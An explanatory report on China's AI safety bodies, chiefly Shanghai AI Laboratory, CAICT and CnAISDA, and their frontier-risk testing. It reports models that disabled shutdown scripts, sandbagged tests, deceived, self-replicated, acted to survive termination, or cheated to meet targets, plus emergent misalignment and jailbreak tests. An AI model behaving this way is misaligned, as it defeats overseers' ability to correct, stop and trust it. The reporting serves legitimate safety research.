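# Chinese AI safety institutions: Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association

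## Which bodies deal with AI safety in China, and which of them hold state power?

China has no single agency that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. About a dozen institutions share the work: ministries, ministry think tanks, technical standards committees, state-backed laboratories, universities and an industry alliance. Since February 2025, eight of them have also used a shared name abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The official list of side events at that month's AI summit in Paris described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

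The China AI Safety and Development Association is a poor fit for the label "AI safety institute" because it neither tests models nor writes rules or standards for them, as several other Chinese bodies do. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. Foreign officials who want to discuss AI risk with China can go to the association, but the people who run the tests work for its member organisations, and the officials who could keep a model off the market work for neither the association nor its members.

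### Anquan, content security and frontier risks

The Chinese term *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which is part of why it is hard to say which bodies deal with AI safety. The term forms the second half of the expressions for national security and cybersecurity, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, regularly speaks of balancing *anquan* and development. An institution that works on AI *anquan* may deal with software failures or threats to the state, and often deals with both.

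AI safety covers a wide range of risks in China. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, catalogues AI risks and remedies in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The risks include invented facts in a model's answers, training data with false or biased content, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and models that escape human control. Few people in London or Washington would consider export controls an AI safety issue. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that State Security Minister Chen Yixin raised another concern on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the framework. He called for stronger AI security on the grounds that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

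Much of the AI safety testing by Chinese institutions concerns content security, which means keeping AI output within China's political and legal limits on speech. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, runs a testing platform called FlagEval. One of its safety categories is whether a model produces text that "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) cites this example from the platform's documentation.

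Frontier risks are severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control. Framework 3.0 describes models that received a command to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script, and continued their task. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable result.

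When Elmgren and Guest examined FlagEval in 2024, it tested whether models would produce material useful for cyberattacks, but not whether they could escape control. A good "safety" score on a Chinese platform can therefore mean that a model stays within censorship limits, while providing almost no evidence about whether it would obey a shutdown command. Interpreting a score requires looking at what the individual test measures.

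Official phrases also need careful reading. The party has long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy whom Elmgren and Guest cite, reads the older uses as referring mainly to national security and the state's own control over the technology. Official statements now also use "control" to mean human control over AI, and the two meanings sometimes appear in the same document. The first version of TC260's framework, in September 2024, already included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

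### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tries to reduce AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a British government summit on the most advanced models at Bletchley Park. China and the other states present signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such systems. Mostly, only the companies that built the systems knew what they could do, and the two governments wanted their own technical staff to check. For instance, the British institute planned to measure whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack.

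Elmgren and Guest describe the core work of these early institutes as technical research (above all, tests for dangerous capabilities), help with standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. The American one has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

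Singer and colleagues found that the China AI Safety and Development Association lacked the British and American institutes' capacity to test models themselves. Its inability to give orders to companies does not by itself set it apart from its foreign counterparts, because neither Britain nor the United States set up its institute as a regulator. Its structure does not set it apart either, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations.

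### Ministries and regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI companies. It began as the office for online censorship and grew into the country's main AI regulator. Under 2023 rules, a company must test a generative AI service and submit it to CAC for review before offering it to the public. Elmgren and Guest expect that CAC would make the decision if China blocked a model because it could replicate itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

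So far, the state has used the review, its strongest instrument, mainly for content security. The tests cover bias, privacy and copyright as well as political content, but Singer and colleagues judge that politically sensitive content is the main concern. CAC has started to move beyond content security. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

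Three other central departments help make AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees and promotes the industry, which gives it a different outlook from a censorship office. The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 that already called for AI to remain under human control, and it helps fund BAAI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, has lately taken a larger role. Singer and colleagues think the NDRC may be the department that supported the association, but could not confirm it. All three joined CAC in signing the 2023 rules on generative AI.

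### The bodies that do the technical work

Institutes under the ministries supply the expertise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT, has evaluated AI products since 2018. Its experts often set out the ministry's view in print and help to draft policy and legislation. CAICT influences companies without legal compulsion. Experts told Elmgren and Guest that firms take part in its tests largely for commercial reasons, since a good score impresses customers. Another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), coordinates more than twenty industry bodies but has little record in AI safety.

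CAC has its own technical support. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the new framework, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology support centre among the contributors. For the previous edition, Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *China* lists the national emergency response centre for computer networks (CNCERT) alongside TC260. There is little public evidence of what else CNCERT does on frontier risks.

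TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration, which answers to the market regulator, but on AI it works under CAC's guidance. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC uses the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. A second committee, TC28/SC42, writes standards for AI in general and has paid less attention to the safety of advanced models.

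The laboratories have weaker ties to the ministries. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with money from the city government, builds AI models and tests models for severe risks. BAAI does similar work in Beijing, with funding from the city government and the science ministry. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has supplied computing power for large models, and some of its researchers publish on AI safety, but its close ties to the Chinese military make it an awkward partner for foreign institutes.

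Tsinghua, in Beijing, matters most among the universities. Its Institute for AI International Governance does policy research and brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and the association lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. CAICT leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and research groups under MIIT's guidance and works through voluntary pledges and shared tests.

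The association's eight members come from these lower tiers: CAICT, CCID, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. They do not include CAC, TC260 or any ministry, and no member can order a company to do anything. When DigiChina published the list, it also did not include two municipal institutes with "AI safety" in their names, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai.

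| Body | Who oversees it | Role in AI safety | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central party and state leadership | Makes rules, reviews services before release, guides TC260 | Yes |
| MIIT | State Council (the cabinet) | Makes rules, promotes the industry | Yes, within its field |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council | Makes rules, issues ethical norms, funds research | Yes, within its field |
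| NDRC | State Council | Makes rules, plans economic policy | Yes, within its field |
| CAICT | MIIT | Tests, helps with standards, advises | No |
| CNCERT | CAC | Technical support, contributed to Framework 2.0 | No |
| TC260 | Standardization Administration, with guidance from CAC | Writes standards | No, unless a regulator relies on a standard |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Tests, contributes to standards, builds models | No |
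| BAAI | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Tests, contributes to standards, builds models | No |
| Tsinghua University | Education ministry and the party | Research, advises | No |
| AIIA | MIIT, through CAICT | Joint tests with CAICT, voluntary pledges | No |
| The association | Unclear; a leading backer cites government support | Represents China abroad, advises | No |

### What "independent" means here

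China's standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and they describe a role for outside researchers in testing and auditing open models. These testers are independent in the sense that they are not the developers. The British institute is likewise independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it is formally no freer of the state, since it is part of a government department. However, Britain also has universities and charities that choose their own leaders and can publicly tell the government when it is wrong.

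Chinese universities and laboratories have much less of that freedom. University presidents are generally party officials. In a study that Elmgren and Guest quote, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the party "exercises extensive control over university administration, staffing, and research priorities". A state-backed laboratory depends on a city or a ministry for its money. This pressure is more likely to affect which tests a laboratory runs and which results it publishes than whether its measurements are correct. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent may be as sound in Shanghai as in London, but an outsider has no good way to see what the laboratory left out.

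Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are also less independent of industry than the phrase "third party" implies. The laboratory competes with some of the developers whose models it examines, and CAICT leads the alliance to which many of the developers it tests belong. A sceptic could reasonably worry about these commercial ties as much as the political ones.

Closeness to the party-state also helps Chinese experts influence policy. Policy ideas in China regularly come through academics, who often advise senior leaders, so a scholar with no ties to the party-state would probably have less influence. Frontier risks are also discussed in public despite political oversight. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, a government-backed event, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao told the audience that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

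## How does Shanghai AI Laboratory test advanced models, and what has it found?

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results for 18 AI models in seven areas of severe risk. No model crossed a "red line", the laboratory's term for the threshold of intolerable risk. Many reached the warning stage, most often because they were good at changing opinions. In February 2026 the laboratory reported on harder tests and 13 newer models. Both rounds tested models that were already available, and there is no public sign that either delayed or changed a release.

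### The laboratory and its own models

Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of the city-funded laboratory, also chairs WG9, TC260's working group for AI safety. The laboratory is a substantial developer, best known for the Intern family of open models. It also built SafeWork-R1, which handles images as well as text and reasons step by step before it answers. Its developers trained it further by rewarding safe behaviour. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference, they claim that this produced "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities".

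SafeWork-R1 belongs to a group of safety projects that Zhou announced at the conference. Another, SafeWork-V1, uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to check code written by AI agents. SafeWork-F1 is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety, and published the test results alongside it.

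The projects build on an idea that Zhou first presented in 2024 and calls the "45-degree law". Under this law, a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, cited the idea as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

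Despite its name, the law is a goal, not an observed regularity. It also doesn't specify how to compare progress on the two axes, since nobody knows how many points of honesty should accompany ten extra points on a mathematics test. The laboratory's own results suggest that developers are some way from meeting the goal. In 2025 it found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined among newly released models.

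The laboratory's safety tests before SafeWork had a narrower aim. In 2024, its researchers and several university partners released SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000 questions in 66 categories of harm and mainly tests whether a chatbot will give a harmful answer. Several of the newer tests give the model tools and a simulated computer system, and measure what it can do with them.

### The six stages of the framework

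The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of the framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, outline version 2.0 in a companion guide that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai. Both versions take a developer through the same six stages:

1. Risk identification. The developer works out how a model could cause severe harm. The framework groups the possibilities into misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as collusion between AI agents.
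2. Risk thresholds. The developer sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is moving towards one.
3. Risk analysis. The developer examines the model before training, before release and after release, to see whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. Risk evaluation. The developer places the model in a zone. Green allows routine use with continuous monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled use, and red means suspending development, deployment or both.
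5. Risk mitigation. The developer reduces the risk until it is acceptable. For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, limits on what goes into and comes out of the model, and oversight of where people use it.
6. Risk governance. Risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company make sure that staff carry out the other stages.

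This is close to what Western developers have written in their safety frameworks. It is only guidance, so when the laboratory places a rival's model in a zone, it is giving an opinion about what that rival should do.

### Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability

To draw the lines, the laboratory looks at three things together, which it calls E-T-C analysis. Tse and colleagues define them as follows:

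- Deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model and the limits on that use. It includes the sector, the users, the regulations and any oversight.
- Threat source (T) is whatever could set off the harm. It may be an attacker, a flaw in the model's own goals, a human mistake, or unexpected behaviour when AI systems interact with their surroundings.
- Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, without additional safeguards, that makes the harm possible. Analysts pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones whose absence would most directly prevent the harm.

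A company with a model that is good at finding mistakes in biology experiments might offer it to vetted scientists through a service the company monitors, or put it online for anyone to download. The capability (C) is identical in both cases, but the environment (E) and the possible attackers (T) are very different, and so is the risk. A test score mostly measures C. The analyst has to judge E and T separately, and the framework has no formula that combines the three into a number, so two careful teams could start from the same scores and choose different zones.

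This scheme works least well for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) are public. The developer of such a model can't check who its users are, monitor what they do or recall it, so the main safeguards that version 2.0 prescribes for the yellow zone stop working. The model's safety training remains, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it.

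Their companion guide therefore adds a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. So the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do with further training, and to set its danger threshold at a lower level of capability than for a model behind a company's own service. They recommend a staged or restricted release for open-weight models in the yellow zone.

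These changes are sensible, but they came more than a year after the laboratory's first results. Thirteen of the 18 models in the July 2025 evaluation were already available to download.

### From a test score to a zone: cyber offence

The laboratory distinguishes two threat scenarios for cyber offence. In the "uplift" scenario, a human attacker uses the model as an assistant and can do more damage than they could without it. In the "autonomy" scenario, the model carries out the attack itself, from the first survey of the target to the final objective. The two scenarios require different capabilities from the model, so they need different tests.

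The testers measure uplift with capture-the-flag exercises, a standard form of training for security professionals, in which the model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. For the laboratory's second evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took exercises from the public benchmark CyBench and ran them inside an isolated system. They tested autonomy with the PACEbench benchmark, which measures whether a model can complete an attack by itself in a realistic environment.

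Liu and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning also did better at the capture-the-flag exercises. The models solved easy and moderately difficult exercises quickly, but consistently failed those that required long-range planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). They also tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors.

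Long-range planning seems to be the main capability limiting models here. A model that lacks it can help with parts of an attack but is unlikely to complete a difficult one alone. This weakness is consistent with the laboratory's July 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, which placed them all in the green zone.

A green rating that rests on a model's poor planning may not hold for its successors, so it has to be rechecked with almost every generation of models. The best CyBench score rose from 25 to 40 in one year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its own test results for the third quarter of 2025.

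### The July 2025 evaluation

For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from the American developers Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one from the French company Mistral. The smallest had 7 billion parameters, and the largest with a published size had 685 billion. The laboratory included both ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, to see whether better reasoning went along with greater risk.

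The laboratory first measured general ability in areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use, so that it could compare risk with capability, as the 45-degree law requires. Scores varied widely. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, Meta's smallest model scored 6.7 per cent, while OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 86.7 per cent.

The laboratory used OpenCompass, a Chinese open-source platform, for most of the general tests, and Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Anyone can download Inspect, so its use in Shanghai is not evidence that the two institutions worked together. However, using the same software means their staff could compare results without first having to agree on how to run a test.

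The risk tests produced these results:

| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Whether a model could solve hacking exercises and get from a weakness in a system to a working attack | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Skill at finding errors in laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, and refusal of improper requests | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
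| Persuasion and manipulation | How far a conversation with the model shifted the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Whether a model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure, or did badly on a test on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Whether a model appeared to follow its developers' goal while it secretly pursued another | All green |
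| Self-replication | Whether an agent could set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Whether several agents worked together to defraud a target | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because its method relates risk to the capability of a single model, whereas the danger of collusion comes from how agents interact.

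The biological and chemical result is the least settled. The laboratory rated the models green for troubleshooting biological procedures, a skill that could help a novice overcome the practical obstacles to making a weapon. Ratings were in the yellow range on tests of hazardous knowledge, which combined what a model knew with whether it refused to share it. The laboratory said it needed detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before it could claim more. "Unable to rule out" reflects the limits of the evidence and falls well short of a finding that most models could help someone make a weapon.

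Persuasion produced the clearest warning, but the test is loose. The laboratory's definition focuses on hidden or unfair influence that works against the target's interests, while the tests measure any significant shift in opinion. A good teacher also shifts opinions, so the yellow ratings probably reflect general skill at argument as much as any tendency to manipulate.

Self-replication received the highest risk rating of any single experiment, at the upper end of the yellow zone. To succeed, an agent had to copy its own parameters, its program code and the software environment it runs in, and get the copy working. For both self-replication and strategic deception, most of the 18 models stayed in the green zone, and the exceptions were all reasoning models. Better reasoning seems to bring these risks, at least when developers do nothing specific to prevent them.

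In the 2025 evaluation, the experiment on "uncontrolled AI research and development" looked for models that appeared obedient while pursuing a hidden goal. It did not test whether AI systems can improve themselves without human help, as the name might suggest. The green ratings are mildly reassuring about that kind of deceit, but they provide little evidence about how much AI research a model could do by itself.

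Thirteen of the 18 models had public weights. If most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, at least five of the models in that zone were open-weight. The framework prescribes controlled deployment for the yellow zone, but nobody could control the deployment of these models because their weights were already public.

### What version 1.5 added in February 2026

The second report covered models available by 31 January 2026. The 13 new models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, as well as Chinese models from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Tencent and Alibaba. Liu and colleagues gave four reasons for the update. Models were quickly getting better at reasoning and coding, and people were increasingly using them as agents that plan and act over many steps. New types of risk called for more detailed tests.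 Open models had also become more widely used, and in late 2025 they accounted for about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

Seven months later, the laboratory updated five of the seven areas and left out collusion and biological and chemical risks. That choice is disappointing, because the laboratory had been least sure of its results on biological and chemical risks and had called for deeper work on them.

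Most of the new material concerned agents. An agent that keeps a memory of past tasks and builds its own tools can change its behaviour without further training. The researchers call the harmful version of this "misevolution". For example, an agent might remember that an unsafe shortcut worked and take it again, or write a tool with a security flaw and keep using it. Adding safety reminders to the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection. The agents still cheated to meet targets and reused tools unsafely at levels the researchers considered significant.

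A related experiment had a more reassuring result. The team monitored OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as it took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues tentatively concluded that interacting with other agents there "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

To examine strategic deception, the laboratory studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in unrelated areas. Models became dishonest across several domains when bad examples made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data. This matters to any company that adapts a model with data it has not fully checked. Lowering the share of bad examples improved honesty slightly but measurably, so cleaning the data reduces the problem without eliminating it.

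The researchers also made the cyber tests harder by adding 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, for a total of 32 environments. They then tried a defence in which one AI system attacks a network and another repairs it, over repeated rounds. This raised the rate at which the systems fixed weaknesses. It is one of the more promising results in the report because it uses AI's ability to attack networks, which is the source of concern, to help protect them.

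Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. The laboratory tested ten of the newer models by having them try to change other models' views. It then developed a training method that cut the shift in opinion by as much as 62 per cent without reducing general ability. The training appears to work by making models harder to persuade, which is useful when agents negotiate with one another but does not protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

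The team also tested agents in a new self-replication scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination. The team reported dangerous failures in how agents multiplied the resources they used and how they acted to survive.

The two reports are hard to compare overall. None of the 13 models in the second report were among the 18 in the first, and many of the tests were new or harder. A worse result in 2026 could therefore come from a more dangerous model or from a better test. Readers could have separated the two effects if the laboratory had retested a few of the old models. The second report's overview of experiments also lacks the zone ratings that made the first one easy to read.

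### A developer that tests its rivals

Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-funded and develops its own models while testing those of its competitors, so readers might expect it to judge its own and other Chinese models leniently.

The laboratory built none of the 18 models it tested in its 2025 report or the 13 in its 2026 report. This removes the risk that it would give its own models flattering scores, but it also means that the reports do not show how SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's model that is supposed to show that safety training works, would do on the same tests.

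The laboratory's published methods offer some protection against unfair treatment of rivals. The reports name the exact version of each model, and much of the testing uses public benchmarks and software. Across the two rounds, 20 of the 31 models were available to download, so an outside team could rerun many of the tests on the same models. This would catch a false score, but it would be less useful for detecting a biased choice of tests or a yellow line set too leniently.

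Weak independence in safety testing is also a problem outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading AI companies on their safety practices, found that several of them, including xAI and Z.ai, were doing more testing than before. But it judged that the tests covered a narrow range of risks and had weak validity, and that outside reviews were "far from independent".

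### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs a second set of tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It created the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and outside verification, and one-off third-party tests do not follow changes over time. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and calculates a risk index for each area.

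The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index on record in each area had risen over the previous year, by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Reasoning models had far higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores. This agrees with the laboratory's finding that reasoning models were the ones that reached the yellow zone for self-replication and deception.

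The two sources agree less closely on biology. Concordia AI found that four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting biological procedures. The laboratory had tested o4-mini a few months earlier and rated this kind of troubleshooting green. Both can be right, since a model may outperform an expert on a written test and still be far from enabling an attack. But a green rating depends heavily on where the tester sets the threshold.

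Concordia AI also found weak safeguards. Only 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than one-fifth. In a test of 31 "jailbreaking" methods, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On a test of honesty, four models scored above 80, while 30 per cent of all models tested scored below 50.

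These results are some evidence against bias towards Chinese companies. The American GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas, though xAI's Grok, also American, showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas, and Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.

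The platform is separate from the laboratory but is not a fully independent check on it, because Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and its technical staff contributed to the laboratory's first evaluation report. Concordia AI's work with Z.ai also ties it to a developer. If the framework overlooks an important kind of risk, the platform could easily overlook it too. Agreement between the two therefore supports the measurements more than the assumptions behind them.

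Given the platform's findings from 2026, the laboratory's green ratings for 2025 models are not a reliable guide to the models people use now. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in July. In August, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform itself.

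### Whether the tests have affected a release

No company has publicly said that a result from Shanghai AI Laboratory led it to delay, restrict or change a model. Such an effect is unlikely because the laboratory tested models that were already available. A bad result could influence the next version or persuade a company to add safeguards to its online service, but it would come too late to stop the tested model's release or to recall a model whose weights were already public.

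The closest thing to an example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages in August 2026. The company cited dual-use risks, meaning the same abilities could serve legitimate and harmful purposes. Selected security partners examined the model first, under controlled conditions. Z.ai then widened access and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present this as an example of their approach in practice. The sequence closely matches what they recommend for the yellow zone, and the laboratory tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, among the 13 in its second round. The framework could plausibly have shaped the company's thinking. But Z.ai relied on its own and its partners' evaluations, and neither the company nor Concordia AI has linked the decision to the laboratory's test results.

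## What does CAICT test, and what have companies promised through it?

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT), invites companies to sign up for its tests and gives them certificates. It seldom tells the public which model got which score, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory chooses the models it tests and publishes their scores by name. CAICT's published tests have covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, invented facts and the misuse of coding models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the first results it released that year were about AI agents on phones and similar devices.

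Seventeen companies signed a set of safety commitments through CAICT in December 2024, and 13 signed another set, on AI agents, in February 2026. The 2024 commitments do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. CAICT, which helped to organise them, is also responsible for following up on them.

### A ministry think tank that also runs an industry alliance

CAICT does research for policymakers, tests products, issues certificates and runs industry bodies. These roles overlap. For example, four people from CAICT, its industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote a 2025 CAICT report on AI safety governance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report also cites foreign work, including German research on jailbreaking and Stanford University's annual index of AI progress.

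Some of CAICT's research is practical advice for companies. Its risk governance report, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), sets out a four-part procedure in which a company builds a governance system, identifies risks, assesses them and responds to them.

CAICT reaches companies mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT is the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. A group of institutions led by four central departments, including MIIT and the internet regulator CAC, founded the alliance in October 2017.

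The alliance describes itself as led by companies. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among the 567 members on its 2020 list, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, the top tier of members. The alliance also helped hand out state money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition, iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million yuan from a state-backed investment fund. So a young company had good reasons to join the alliance's projects, whatever it thought of their content.

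Some of the alliance's voluntary pledges have led to binding rules. In 2019 and 2020, working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a joint self-discipline pledge. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, says these formed the basis for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore have a reason to take the alliance's newer pledges seriously, even though nobody can enforce them yet.

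### The benchmark's first two years

CAICT runs AI tests on a platform called Fangsheng, which checks a model's output for problems including gender bias, violent content, and offences against public order and morality. A CAICT report on the platform also prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity.

In April 2024 CAICT and the alliance released the first results from their AI Safety Benchmark. The original benchmark covered content safety, application safety and adversarial safety (how well a model withstands attempts to trick it). It also included topics that ChinAI's *Abandoned?* translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". These topics relate to frontier risks, but only loosely if the test consists of asking a chatbot questions, because a model's answers about power are little evidence of what it would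 do as an agent with access to a computer.

In mid-2025 ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, found that CAICT was publishing new results from its safety benchmark every quarter. Two other Chinese safety benchmarks, one from the SuperCLUE group and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory with Fudan University, had gone about a year and a half without an update.

The subject of those results changed from quarter to quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against attacks including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model reads. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. In the hallucination tests in CAICT's 2025 governance report, all 15 models had rates above 10 per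 cent, and the rates varied widely.

CAICT's published work became narrower in 2025. Its results that year covered only hallucination and the security of coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The questions about power and hostility to humans no longer appeared in them. ChinAI had at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected this in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because it had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models from July 2025.

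### What the tests of coding models found

The coding tests are CAICT's most informative published work on a severe risk. CAICT tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It released the full results in November 2025 and warned that such models could make large-scale, automated cyberattacks possible.

CAICT tested models on three kinds of task: writing a program from a description (text-to-code), rewriting an existing program (code-to-code) and explaining one (code-to-text). It looked for ordinary malfunctions, such as faulty code, as well as help with malicious software.

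The text-to-code results were the most worrying. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of more advanced attack prompts and resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. The code-to-text tasks also produced errors, but CAICT considered them less open to misuse.

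CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the mildest rating. In the same summer, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave all 18 models it tested, several of them from Alibaba and DeepSeek, a green rating for cyber offence. These results are compatible because the laboratory tested whether a model was skilled enough to break into systems, while much of CAICT's test concerned whether a model would refuse to write harmful code. A model can be too weak to carry out a difficult attack and still give a novice usable malware.

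No single Chinese institution combines the kinds of results that the laboratory and CAICT report. A policymaker who read only the laboratory's report would probably worry too little about petty criminals, and one who read only CAICT's might overestimate what the models could do alone.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

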